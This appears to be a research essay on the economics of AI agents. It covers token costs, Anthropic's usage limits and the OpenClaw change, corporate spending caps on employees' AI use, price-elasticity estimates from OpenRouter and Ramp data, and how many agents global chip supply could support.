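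Better models can also do longer jobs, which raises the bill even when each token is cheap. Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million tokens per attempt on *OWE-Bench*, at a cost of $105. That is about 50 cents per million tokens, a sixteenth of the model's list price for fresh input.

The best results can cost much more than slightly worse ones. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2% at $235 an attempt and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 41.2% at $52, so Astra cost four and a half times as much for three more percentage points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, cost $1.37 an attempt but scored only 12.4%.

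### Does the newest capability stay expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that AI progress was becoming more expensive to use. Developers were relying on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. In Ord's view, most of the gains came from teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every customer, but longer outputs add to the cost each time the model is used.

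Ord's main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. o1's score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation for answering (inference), but only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain, with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. On that trend, reinforcement learning would have to grow by 100 × 100, or 10,000 times, to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

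In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain replied that although new abilities often arrive with long outputs and high running costs, the cost of any fixed level of ability then falls quickly. Denain's example was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

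Part of this saving depends on the buyer choosing a lower effort setting. Denain compared o4-mini at high effort with GPT-5.2 at low effort, and someone who left the newer model on high would have saved less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, kept effort high for every model in its main tests and found that newer models needed fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks. FrontierMath was one of the two without a clear drop, although the study used only 12 of its problems.

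Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because a newer training method had produced improvement at more than twice the rate of an older one in smaller experiments. The reply makes a strong case that costs fall after a capability appears, but it is less conclusive about what the next new capability will cost at launch.

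*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines launch costs using a chart from METR, a group that measures AI models by the length of task they can complete half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a person. Ord divided the cost of reaching each length by the number of hours to get an hourly rate, which can be compared with a software engineer's $120. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical, but much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half.

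These rates are probably too high. METR estimated the OpenAI models' prices from the price of o1, an expensive model, and Ord warns against relying on those estimates. The chart also shows the spending allowed on each task, which has to cover the longest tasks a model solves. Dividing that limit by the length of a medium-length task overstates its hourly cost. The essay gives good reason to think agents cost more per hour near the limit of their ability, but only weak evidence that this cost rises from one generation of models to the next.

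Ord and Denain mostly describe different buyers. Denain imagines a task that costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the task still costs $2,000 after two years. A buyer who always wants the newest ability may face another $50,000 bill each year, while one who is content with the original task soon pays very little. Denain adds that the decline could slow because capable models may have a minimum size, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

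### Which capability does large-scale agent activity need?

Most large-scale activity seems to need much less ability than the best models have. In December 2025, nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the index, while the best model scored above 0.7. Models used for translation averaged 0.32 and those used for trivia 0.37. Routine messages and half-hourly checks of a to-do list are probably closer to translation and trivia than to advanced engineering, so their cost depends on the price of a level of ability that models reached some time ago.

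Programming is the main exception. It accounts for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens and has the highest average score of any category, 0.51. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, so programming is probably a smaller share of AI use elsewhere.

Some dangerous work also needs strong models and long runs. In the AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still solving more tasks as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Cost can limit how many people run such attacks at first, but this limit weakens as the models age. If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, work that costs $105 an attempt today, like Fable 5.2's engineering, would cost $8 to $21 after one year and $0.62 to $4.20 after two.

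## Has cost in fact limited how many agents run and for how long?

Cost has limited some of the heaviest users of agents, but it has mostly changed which models they run. There is much less evidence that it made them turn their agents off. Most of the evidence comes from three episodes in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies or employers stopped paying for all the agent use people wanted.

A subscriber on a flat-rate plan pays nothing extra when an agent takes another step, and neither does an employee whose company pays by the token. The provider or the company bears the cost instead, and has a reason to set limits once the cost gets large enough.

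### Anthropic's weekly limits

In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions, which would start in late August alongside its existing five-hour limits. Willison (2025) quoted the company's explanation that some customers were running its coding agent, Claude Code, "continuously in the background, 24/7". One had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. If that was one month's use, the customer paid at most 1% of the metered price.

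The new limits were much tighter for the expensive model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic told customers on its largest plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, its mid-range model, and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4, its most capable one. A subscriber could still keep one Sonnet agent running for all 168 hours of the week, and perhaps a second, but an Opus agent running nonstop would use up its allowance in less than two days. Further use cost the standard metered rate.

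Some people clearly will run an agent around the clock when extra use is free, but it is harder to tell how many. Anthropic also complained that some subscribers shared accounts or resold access, and an account with several users can look like one person whose agent never stops.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The rest weren't using their full allowance, even though using more tokens would have cost them nothing, so the price of tokens can't explain why most subscribers used so little. Many probably used Claude only for chat. The five-hour limits may have restricted some, and others may have had no work to give an agent overnight.

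Heavy users who reached the weekly limit had to pay for more use, wait, or move to another provider. Their choices could show whether cost limits agent use, but Anthropic announced the limit before they faced that decision and doesn't seem to have published figures on what they chose.

### OpenClaw loses the flat rate

On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent tools, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but they had to pay separately for its usage. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and up to 30% off prepaid bundles.

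Anthropic gave capacity as its reason. It told customers in an email, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), that the tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way people used these tools and was giving priority to customers of its own products.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, thought the motive was competitive and accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed product and then locking out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin tried to change the company's mind and got the change delayed by a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

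Both explanations could be true. Subscriptions continued to cover Claude Code, which is also an agent, so Anthropic wasn't simply charging for agent use. But Anthropic controls how Claude Code builds its prompts and reuses cached text, and it has no such control over an outside program like OpenClaw. An OpenClaw session could well cost Anthropic more than a Claude Code session that does the same work.

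Estimates of how much usage OpenClaw users had been getting for their flat fee vary widely. The Next Web estimated that a full day of running OpenClaw would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at metered prices, but gave no source. Users described far smaller bills. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports spending just over $400 on Claude in a week and says $50 a day is easy to reach with an expensive model.

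*OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, by an analyst at the research company Forrester, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The analyst had been using an assistant for coding, document review, exercise, diet and family obligations. On metered pricing it would have cost $25 to $50 a day, which the analyst called unacceptable. The analyst first considered running a model at home, but their graphics card had too little memory and a suitable Apple computer had a five-month wait. They then sent the assistant's requests to Kimi 2.5, a cheaper Chinese model, and kept the Claude subscription for serious coding.

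Switching to a cheaper model cut the assistant's cost about twentyfold, from $25 to $50 a day down to between $1.25 and $2.50. The analyst evidently valued the assistant at more than the new price but less than the old one, so this is a clear case of someone refusing to run an agent at a given price. However, the assistant kept running on the cheaper model. A price increase by one provider can limit an agent's use only to the extent that other adequate models are also expensive.

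The Hugging Face post describes avoiding metered prices another way, with a $10-a-month subscription from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. This replaces one flat rate with another, so each further step again adds nothing to the user's bill. Cheaper models aren't always good enough, though. The post also reports that Claude solved problems that OpenAI's Codex left unsolved, and its author paid the $400.

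The Next Web cited an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running when Anthropic made the change. Nobody seems to have published another count a month later, and individual users' reports are not enough to establish whether the total number of running agents fell.

### How often an agent wakes

OpenClaw's timer shows persistence more directly, because the operator chooses how often the agent wakes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent wakes every half hour by default, but every hour for users who sign in with an Anthropic subscription. If cost to the user determined the interval, metered users would have the longer one, since they pay for each wake and subscribers don't. The documentation doesn't explain the difference. The developers may have wanted to save subscribers' limited allowances, in which case these agents woke less often because of the provider's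 quota, not the price per token.

The developers have also added ways to skip a wake. If the agent's checklist is empty, the program doesn't call the model, "to save API calls". It also skips the call when the checklist contains only timed tasks and none is due. Here cost does reduce how often an agent runs, although the skipped wakes are ones with nothing to do, which had been common. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, an essay by a user, describes most of the tokens in these wakes as pure overhead, because the agent loads its whole memory whether or not it has a task.

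Most of the documentation's advice on saving money makes each wake cheaper and leaves the schedule alone. Sending the full conversation history takes about 100,000 tokens per wake, while a fresh session takes 2,000 to 5,000. At $5 per million input tokens, and ignoring output, the choices compare as follows:

| Setting | Wakes per day | Input cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, every 30 minutes | 48 | $24 |
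| Full history, every hour | 24 | $12 |
| Fresh session, every 30 minutes | 48 | $0.48 to $1.20 |

Waking the agent half as often halves the cost. Starting each wake with a fresh session cuts the cost by at least 95% without making the agent act less often. The developers also suggest using a cheaper model for wakes, such as one small enough to run on the operator's own computer with no charge per token.

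Some users lengthen the interval between an agent's wakes to save money, and guides to OpenClaw recommend it. One user who did so expected the bill to fall in proportion, but it kept growing. The user then searched the agent's logs for the sessions that used the most tokens. A set of changes eventually cut daily use from about 2.2 million tokens to 256,000, and waking the agent once a day accounted for only a small part of the reduction.

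Cost therefore made this user's agent wake less often, as expected if cost limits persistence. But this response is probably common only among people who watch their bills. The Hugging Face post mentions others who lost $20 overnight to a badly configured timer.

### Companies that encouraged heavy use and then capped it

In early 2026 some large employers urged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. A Meta employee built a dashboard that ranked the 250 heaviest users. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that one person used about 280 billion, an average of roughly 108,000 a second. Some employees had agents do research for hours just to climb the ranking.

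The employees running these agents paid nothing and gained status from using more, so under the break-even rule even a step that produced nothing useful was worth taking for them. This is the strongest example of agents running longer because their users didn't pay for usage, although the ranking added a motive that a flat-rate subscriber doesn't have.

Uber had leaderboards too, and it used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, as the company confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Employees can ask to go over the limit. Before Uber set the limit, Andrew Macdonald, its president and chief operating officer, said on a podcast that it was hard to connect the company's use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers (Fortune, 2026).

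The overspending was partly a forecasting error. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. The cap is also generous. An engineer who used two tools to the limit would cost Uber $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for its American software engineers. Willison's own heavy use came to about $1,000 a month with each of two providers, which would fit under the cap, but he paid only $100 a month for each through individual subscriptions.

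By June more companies had reversed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) listed AT&T, Meta and Walmart alongside Uber as companies limiting AI use, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Microsoft later introduced budget limits for its engineers, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. In November, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) reported that Apple had lowered its existing cap on employees' AI spending.

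Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found that most had a cap, but the amounts varied widely. Their figures appear below with Uber's and those from Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026).

| Company | Monthly limit per employee |
|---|---|
| A large US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
| One of the world's largest drug companies | $500 |
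| Salesforce (sales, customer success and services staff) | $100 to $1,000, depending on role |
| Uber | $1,500 for each coding tool |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 |

The timing is clearest at the bank Citi, whose AI supplier moved it from a flat subscription to usage-based billing in June 2026. On June 24 Citi switched off Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its staff, according to an internal email that 404 Media obtained and Nolan (2026) summarised in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*. In the email, Citi blamed these models for most of its high consumption. It had already been urging staff to choose less powerful models, and it still let them use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller OpenAI model.

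When extra use went from free to metered, Citi and the Forrester analyst both gave up the expensive models but kept using AI. Other companies made the same choice. The aerospace manufacturer turned off Opus 4.8, and a travel company with 1,500 employees changed its default from Opus to Sonnet but kept Opus as an option.

### Did the caps reduce agent activity?

Spending caps did limit some people's use. When the aerospace manufacturer introduced its $250 limit, a few heavy users spent the whole amount in four days. But most employees at many of the companies that Huang and colleagues interviewed never came close to their limits, and a Salesforce team that tried out the new budgets spent less than they allowed. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Huang and colleagues cite, the average Claude Code user spends $150 to $250 a month, and only a tenth of users spend more than $30 a day.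 Someone who spent $30 on each of 22 working days would spend $660 a month, less than half of Uber's limit for one tool.

Employees who do reach a limit often find a cheaper way to get the same result. Some with a Microsoft 365 subscription draft their ideas in its standard Copilot chatbot, which doesn't count against their token budget, and then use Claude or Codex for the final work.

Uber's own account leaves unclear whether its spending cap reduced agent activity. In August its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools had quadrupled while costs fell. He credited better caching, different default models and a display showing engineers their hourly spending. He added that Uber had not achieved this by restricting access, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the $1,500 cap. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through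 its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, notes that Neppalli Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. Its agents may well have taken more steps after the cap.

An employer's fixed dollar cap also allows more agent activity as prices fall, unless staff spend the savings on better models. Uber's cap of $1,500 a month would pay for four agents that wake every half hour on GPT-6 Astra, or 226 on GPT-5.6 Luna.

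Companies were reacting to the size of their bills more than to the price of a token. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that token costs at the big companies Bain advises had been doubling almost every other month (ABC News, *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending*, 2026). Wang gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. Apple and Salesforce set their limits in autumn, after the average price per token had fallen by about half from its spring peak. If price alone had driven the caps, companies should have been relaxing them by then.

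### The dispute over Accenture

In October 2026, 404 Media reported that the consulting company Accenture would fund only $29 of Claude use a month for many employees (Cox 2026, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*). The article quotes an internal announcement that required a specific project or team to pay for anything above that. Some employees had been using $500 to $1,000 a month, and one said the company had taken away their access altogether.

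Accenture denied that the $29 was a cap. It told Forbes that reports of a "firm limit" were incorrect and that the figure illustrated "one part of the funding approach" (quoted in Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*).

The announcement and the denial are compatible. Accenture appears to have stopped funding this use centrally and started charging the project that benefits, so employees can spend more than $29 if a project's budget covers it. This is closer to metering than to a quota. A manager who has to take $800 out of a project's budget has a reason to ask whether the work is worth it, which nobody had when head office paid. Employees whose manager refuses still face a limit in practice.

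Employees first looked for someone else to pay. Some tried to move to a premium plan that included $250 of tokens a week (about $1,080 a month), which would cover their existing use without charging the project. Cox's report doesn't follow them long enough to show whether they ended up using less.

According to Accenture's guidance to clients, published in July and cited in *Our AI agent experience* (Joe Mohen and Cohen, 2026), some of the company's environments received hundreds of requests a day to raise individual spending limits. This is good evidence that the limits were stopping people from doing something they wanted to do, but it doesn't show how valuable the work was or how much of it involved agents.

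### Companies that did not cap

Huang and colleagues found two kinds of companies that have set no limit. Many banks and asset managers give their staff so few AI tools that cost isn't a concern. Other companies, including SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Huang and colleagues work, believe that the extra output justifies the bill. A handful of SemiAnalysis employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day, while others spend almost nothing.

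Softer arrangements are also common. A cybersecurity company set spending guidelines of $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, and a manager talks to anyone who goes over. A large American airline pays for tokens out of each project's budget, along with travel and contractors, in proportion to the project's expected revenue.

The software company SAP suspended most travel and hiring because of the rising cost of AI, with exceptions for travel and hiring related to AI, according to 404 Media's *Software Giant SAP Stops Most Travel and Hiring*. Unlike Uber, SAP cut other spending, and the article doesn't report any limits on its AI use.

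Mohen and Cohen argue that caps on token spending are a mistake because good uses save far more than the tokens cost. In their main example, an agency quoted $60,000 for a website, and three employees with no experience built it in three days for a few hundred dollars in tokens. Mohen and Cohen favour more spending and chose this example, so it can't establish what typical use is worth. But it does illustrate that a cap limits spending regardless of its value. A cap of $250 a month could block that website while letting an employee spend the full amount on worthless tasks.

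SemiAnalysis also has an interest in the answer, because it sells research to investors on how fast AI revenue will grow. It found many of its interviewees at an AI industry conference, so its conclusion that reports of a spending crisis are overblown deserves some caution on both counts. The finding that most employees stay far below their caps is easier to accept, because it matches Anthropic's experience with subscribers.

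### Was it cost, or something else?

Price is only one reason an operator might leave an agent off. The operator may also have nothing useful for it to do, or may not trust it to work alone. Both of these reasons seem to have mattered, since most subscribers didn't use up an allowance they had already paid for, and most employees didn't spend budgets that cost them nothing. Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings told the Associated Press that it is "very easy to create something you don't need with AI".

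The effects of reliability and cost are also hard to separate, because both determine whether an agent breaks even. Suppose a task is worth $10 and each attempt costs $2. An agent that succeeds a tenth of the time isn't worth running, because the expected gain per attempt is only $1. It becomes worth running if the cost per attempt falls below $1 or the success rate rises above a fifth. Prices fell and agents became more reliable during 2025 and 2026, so timing alone can't show which of the two caused an increase in agent use over those years.

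Scarce computing hardware can also limit agent activity. Anthropic attributed both of its changes partly to strain on its systems. A provider that has run out of chips has to turn some work away whatever the price, and metering is one way to choose which work.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of cost. Anthropic's April change was close to a natural experiment, because extra use became expensive for subscribers who ran OpenClaw but stayed free, up to a limit, for those who ran Claude Code. Comparing the two groups before and after April 4 could show how much the higher price reduced the number of steps. The comparison would need to include steps on other companies' models, because otherwise a user like the Forrester analyst would appear to have quit.

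The evidence is good enough to conclude that metered prices for the best models stop some people from running agents on them all day, and that free use encourages waste. It is too limited to estimate how much metered prices reduce the number of agents or how long they run. It also comes almost entirely from hobbyists, developers and office workers, and none of the three episodes shows whether cost has held back people who use agents for spam or fraud.

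## How much more do agents run when prices fall, and does the supply of chips set a ceiling?

Market data give a rough figure for how much total use depends on price, which stories about caps and switched models can't provide. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. The more careful estimates for tokens are close to one, so use about doubles when the price halves. The chips that manufacturers can build by the end of 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the best models, or nearly two billion on a cheaper one. Chip supply therefore limits routine agents much less than the most capable ones.

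### Why an elasticity of one matters

For large price changes, elasticity is

ln(use after / use before) / ln(price before / price after)

Spending is price multiplied by use, so the elasticity also determines whether a price cut raises or lowers the total bill. If the price falls tenfold, use and spending change as follows:

| Elasticity | Use multiplies by | Spending multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
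| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |

Investors care whether the elasticity is above one, because only then does a price cut raise sellers' revenue. Falling prices increase agent use at any elasticity above zero. At an elasticity of one, if prices fall to a tenth of their earlier level, use rises tenfold and the market's total spending stays the same.

William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. In discussions of AI, the "Jevons paradox" usually means that cheaper tokens raise total spending, which requires an elasticity above one. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in mid-2026 that this was already happening. Fortune (2026) supported his claim by citing Silicon Data's index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But the index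 tracks the average price of a token, so it can't be used to tell whether total spending rose.

### What happens when one seller cuts its price

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand from 2025 data on OpenRouter. They compared companies that host the same model, because expensive models are usually better than cheap ones, which would make a comparison between models misleading. They measured how each host's token sales changed as its price moved from day to day, controlling for differences such as speed. The elasticity was just above one for each pairing of a model and a host.

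Most of this evidence must come from open-weight models, because a closed model's price is nearly the same everywhere and seldom changes. Prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations for open models and 0.9% for closed ones, weighted by use.

The estimate probably overstates how much total use responds to price. A developer who moves an agent to a cheaper host increases that host's sales without running the agent any more. Demirer and colleagues conclude that falling prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They also say they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. For example, a host that cuts its price because business is slow would make customers look less responsive than they are.

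Many buyers don't choose the cheapest model. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, found that open-weight models had reached only about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Benchmarks may miss differences in quality that buyers notice, or buyers may worry about privacy and support. Some buyers do switch quickly. Chinese open-weight models grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, although those models were also getting better.

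### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenRouter ran something closer to an experiment in the summer of 2026, when it halved the price of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra from July 27 to August 14. Three days in, OpenAI made its own cuts, which brought the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. Sol, the largest model in the family, stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared average daily use during the discount with the 19 days before it:

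| Model | Price cut | Use multiplied by | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 | 1.14 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 | 1.88 |
| Sol | None | 1.11 | |

For Luna, the calculation is ln(13.8) / ln(10) = 1.14. Spending on Luna rose by about 38% and spending on Terra more than doubled.

These figures describe two products, and a product can grow by taking customers from others. If half of Luna's extra tokens would have gone to another model without the discount, the discount raised total use by 6.4 times Luna's original volume instead of 12.8 times. The elasticity would then be 0.87, and spending grows only when it is above 1.

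OpenRouter believes that most of the gain came from rivals, but the number of customers who switched can't be determined from shares alone. Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of its tokens, while competitors lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9. However, a seller can lose share without losing any business. If use of Terra and Luna had risen twelvefold while use of everything else stayed the same, the pair would still have reached 7.8% of all tokens, and competitors would have lost 6.6 points. Some customers surely switched, but use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly during the discount.

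The response may also look larger than it was because of the timing. All three models launched on July 9, so developers were still discovering them in the comparison period. Sol, which launched the same day and barely grew, is a useful check on this, but it probably attracted different customers. A temporary discount also gives people a reason to bring work forward.

Then OpenRouter's discount ended, which doubled the price of Luna and Terra, but use rose to an average of 1.38 times the discount-period level over the next six days. Only about a third of the customers who had used the discounted models kept using them, and OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large users. Six days is a short time, but a few customers starting big projects can clearly outweigh the effect of a doubled price.

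### How growth in demand inflates the estimates

Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reported much higher elasticities, 4.3 for Ramp's business customers and 6.8 for OpenRouter. On Ramp, token use had grown 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. The 4.3 seems to come from comparing that growth in use with a 43% fall in price. Dividing spending by token use gives a 58% fall in the price per token, which would lower the elasticity to 2.8.

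The larger problem is that the calculation attributes all of the growth to price, even though more companies adopted AI over the period and better models could do more of their work. If use would have grown fivefold at constant prices, the fall in price accounts for only the remaining factor of 2.2, and the elasticity is about 0.9.

Growth of that kind is realistic. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, while the average price per token on OpenRouter stayed fairly level during 2025. Tunguz also cites Anthropic, whose quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% when Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost per task. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so these figures don't show how much of the growth came from the lower cost.

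OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell during 2026 from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The latest figure is much closer to one than to zero, although Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) describes the measure as falling ever closer to zero. At zero, cheaper tokens would not increase use, but OpenRouter's paid use rose 39% over the latest four-week period while spending stayed flat.

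Customers may not have become less responsive, either. If use grows by a factor g for reasons other than price, a simple comparison of use and price gives

measured elasticity = true elasticity + ln(g) / ln(price before / price after)

The last term becomes very large when the price hardly moves. If the true elasticity is 0.6 and use grows 50% a quarter for other reasons, the measured elasticity is 5.5 in a quarter when the price falls 8% and 1.2 in a quarter when it halves. These assumed numbers reproduce OpenRouter's second-quarter and fourth-quarter figures with no change in how customers respond to price. Prices moved less early in the year, when use and spending grew at similar rates, so this effect could explain a good part of the decline in measured elasticity.

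### Flat spending at Ramp

Ramp's data on American businesses point to an elasticity near one in late summer 2026. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that token use had risen while spending held flat for two months in a row, which had not happened before. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warned that the extra volume might not offset lower prices. Much of the new use was on cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet.

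A fixed budget can produce the same pattern. An employee who always spends the full $1,500 allowance buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, an elasticity of exactly one, regardless of what the extra work is worth. Most employees stay well below their caps, but the heaviest users account for much of the total use.

A small number of companies can also move Ramp's figures. In August, monthly AI spending per employee at a typical company in the top 1% fell 9.7% to $7,205, a drop that Kharazian thought might partly reflect summer holidays. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that this figure had risen to $10,200 by October, when total spending rose 1.65% from the previous month to a new peak. The top 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers, while the median company spends $16.32 per employee. Ramp's data also exclude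 direct contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Tunguz says Anthropic makes nearly half of its revenue.

Price still seems to limit demand for the newest models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that businesses adopted Claude Fable 5 more slowly than expected. The model launched at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5.

More tokens don't necessarily mean more agents running unattended. An agent that worked around the clock would do a seventh of its work, or 14.3%, on Sundays. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions was almost the same, at 6.5%. Even if round-the-clock agents were responsible for all Sunday token use, they could have accounted for at most 44% of total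 use, and their real share is probably much smaller.

Kharazian concludes that staff still start and supervise most use during working hours. The weekly pattern doesn't rule out agents running overnight from Monday to Thursday, or unattended agents answering customers who write mainly on weekdays. But it suggests that few businesses had yet responded to falling prices by leaving agents running all week.

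### Uses that don't exist yet

All of these estimates come from prices that people have already paid. They can't predict what will happen if the price falls another hundredfold, because some uses won't exist until then.

The elasticity of demand measured during one price drop can fail to predict the response to the next. Suppose a million possible actions are worth more than a cent each, a billion are worth between a hundredth and a tenth of a cent, and none are worth an amount in between. When the cost per action falls from a cent to a tenth of a cent, people run no additional actions, so the measured elasticity is zero. When the cost falls to a hundredth of a cent, the number of worthwhile actions rises about a thousandfold, for an elasticity of about three.

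Developers also need time to build products around a new price. An app that keeps an agent running for every customer makes no sense at $10 a day but might at ten cents. Short-run estimates, such as those from daily price changes, miss the demand from such products, so long-run elasticity is probably higher than short-run elasticity, though nobody has enough years of data to say by how much.

Tunguz notes that the use of artificial light grew 25,000-fold over a long period, while spending on it stayed flat as a share of the economy. If AI followed a similar path, investors would be disappointed, but agents would still take an enormous number of actions.

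### How many agents could the chips run?

The world's supply of chips limits how many agents can run at once. The basic way to estimate this limit is to divide the available computing power by the amount one agent needs. *Counting AGIs*, an essay from November 2024, used this method to consider how many human-level AI systems could run at once. Li and Bye (2026) applied a version of it to current agents in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI.

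One estimate of how many AI agents could run at once starts with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The estimate uses projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model.

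On the most capable models, the hardware could run enough agents to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, which implies about 33 to 167 million agents. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers.

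Choosing the cheaper model therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of 11 to 58. The comparison covers only hours and doesn't account for two differences: agents can work faster than people, and the quality of their work varies.

The ceiling is also much higher for agents that are idle most of the time. The benchmark company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. Its slowest tier for DeepSeek V4 Pro requires 20 tokens a second and a first token within ten seconds. At that speed, an agent that runs every half hour and writes 500 tokens each time is active for about 35 seconds per run, or 28 minutes a day. About 50 such agents could take turns on one continuous session, so the 1.9 billion sessions could serve nearly 100 billion agents.

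Short messages need equally little capacity, so the supply of chips would hardly limit unwanted mail. If each message took 35 seconds to write, 1% of those sessions could produce about 47 billion a day, nearly six for every person alive.

The actual number of agents will be lower than the ceiling because builders need time to construct data centres and connect the chips, and companies use part of their hardware to train new models. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers. On that assumption, the chips could run about 7 to 33 million paid agents on the best models and 380 million on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

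### Does electricity set a lower ceiling?

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 system can support 61,400 agents per megawatt. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts, roughly the output of 31 large nuclear reactors. A complete data centre would probably draw more, because the reported figures imply less than a kilowatt per GPU.

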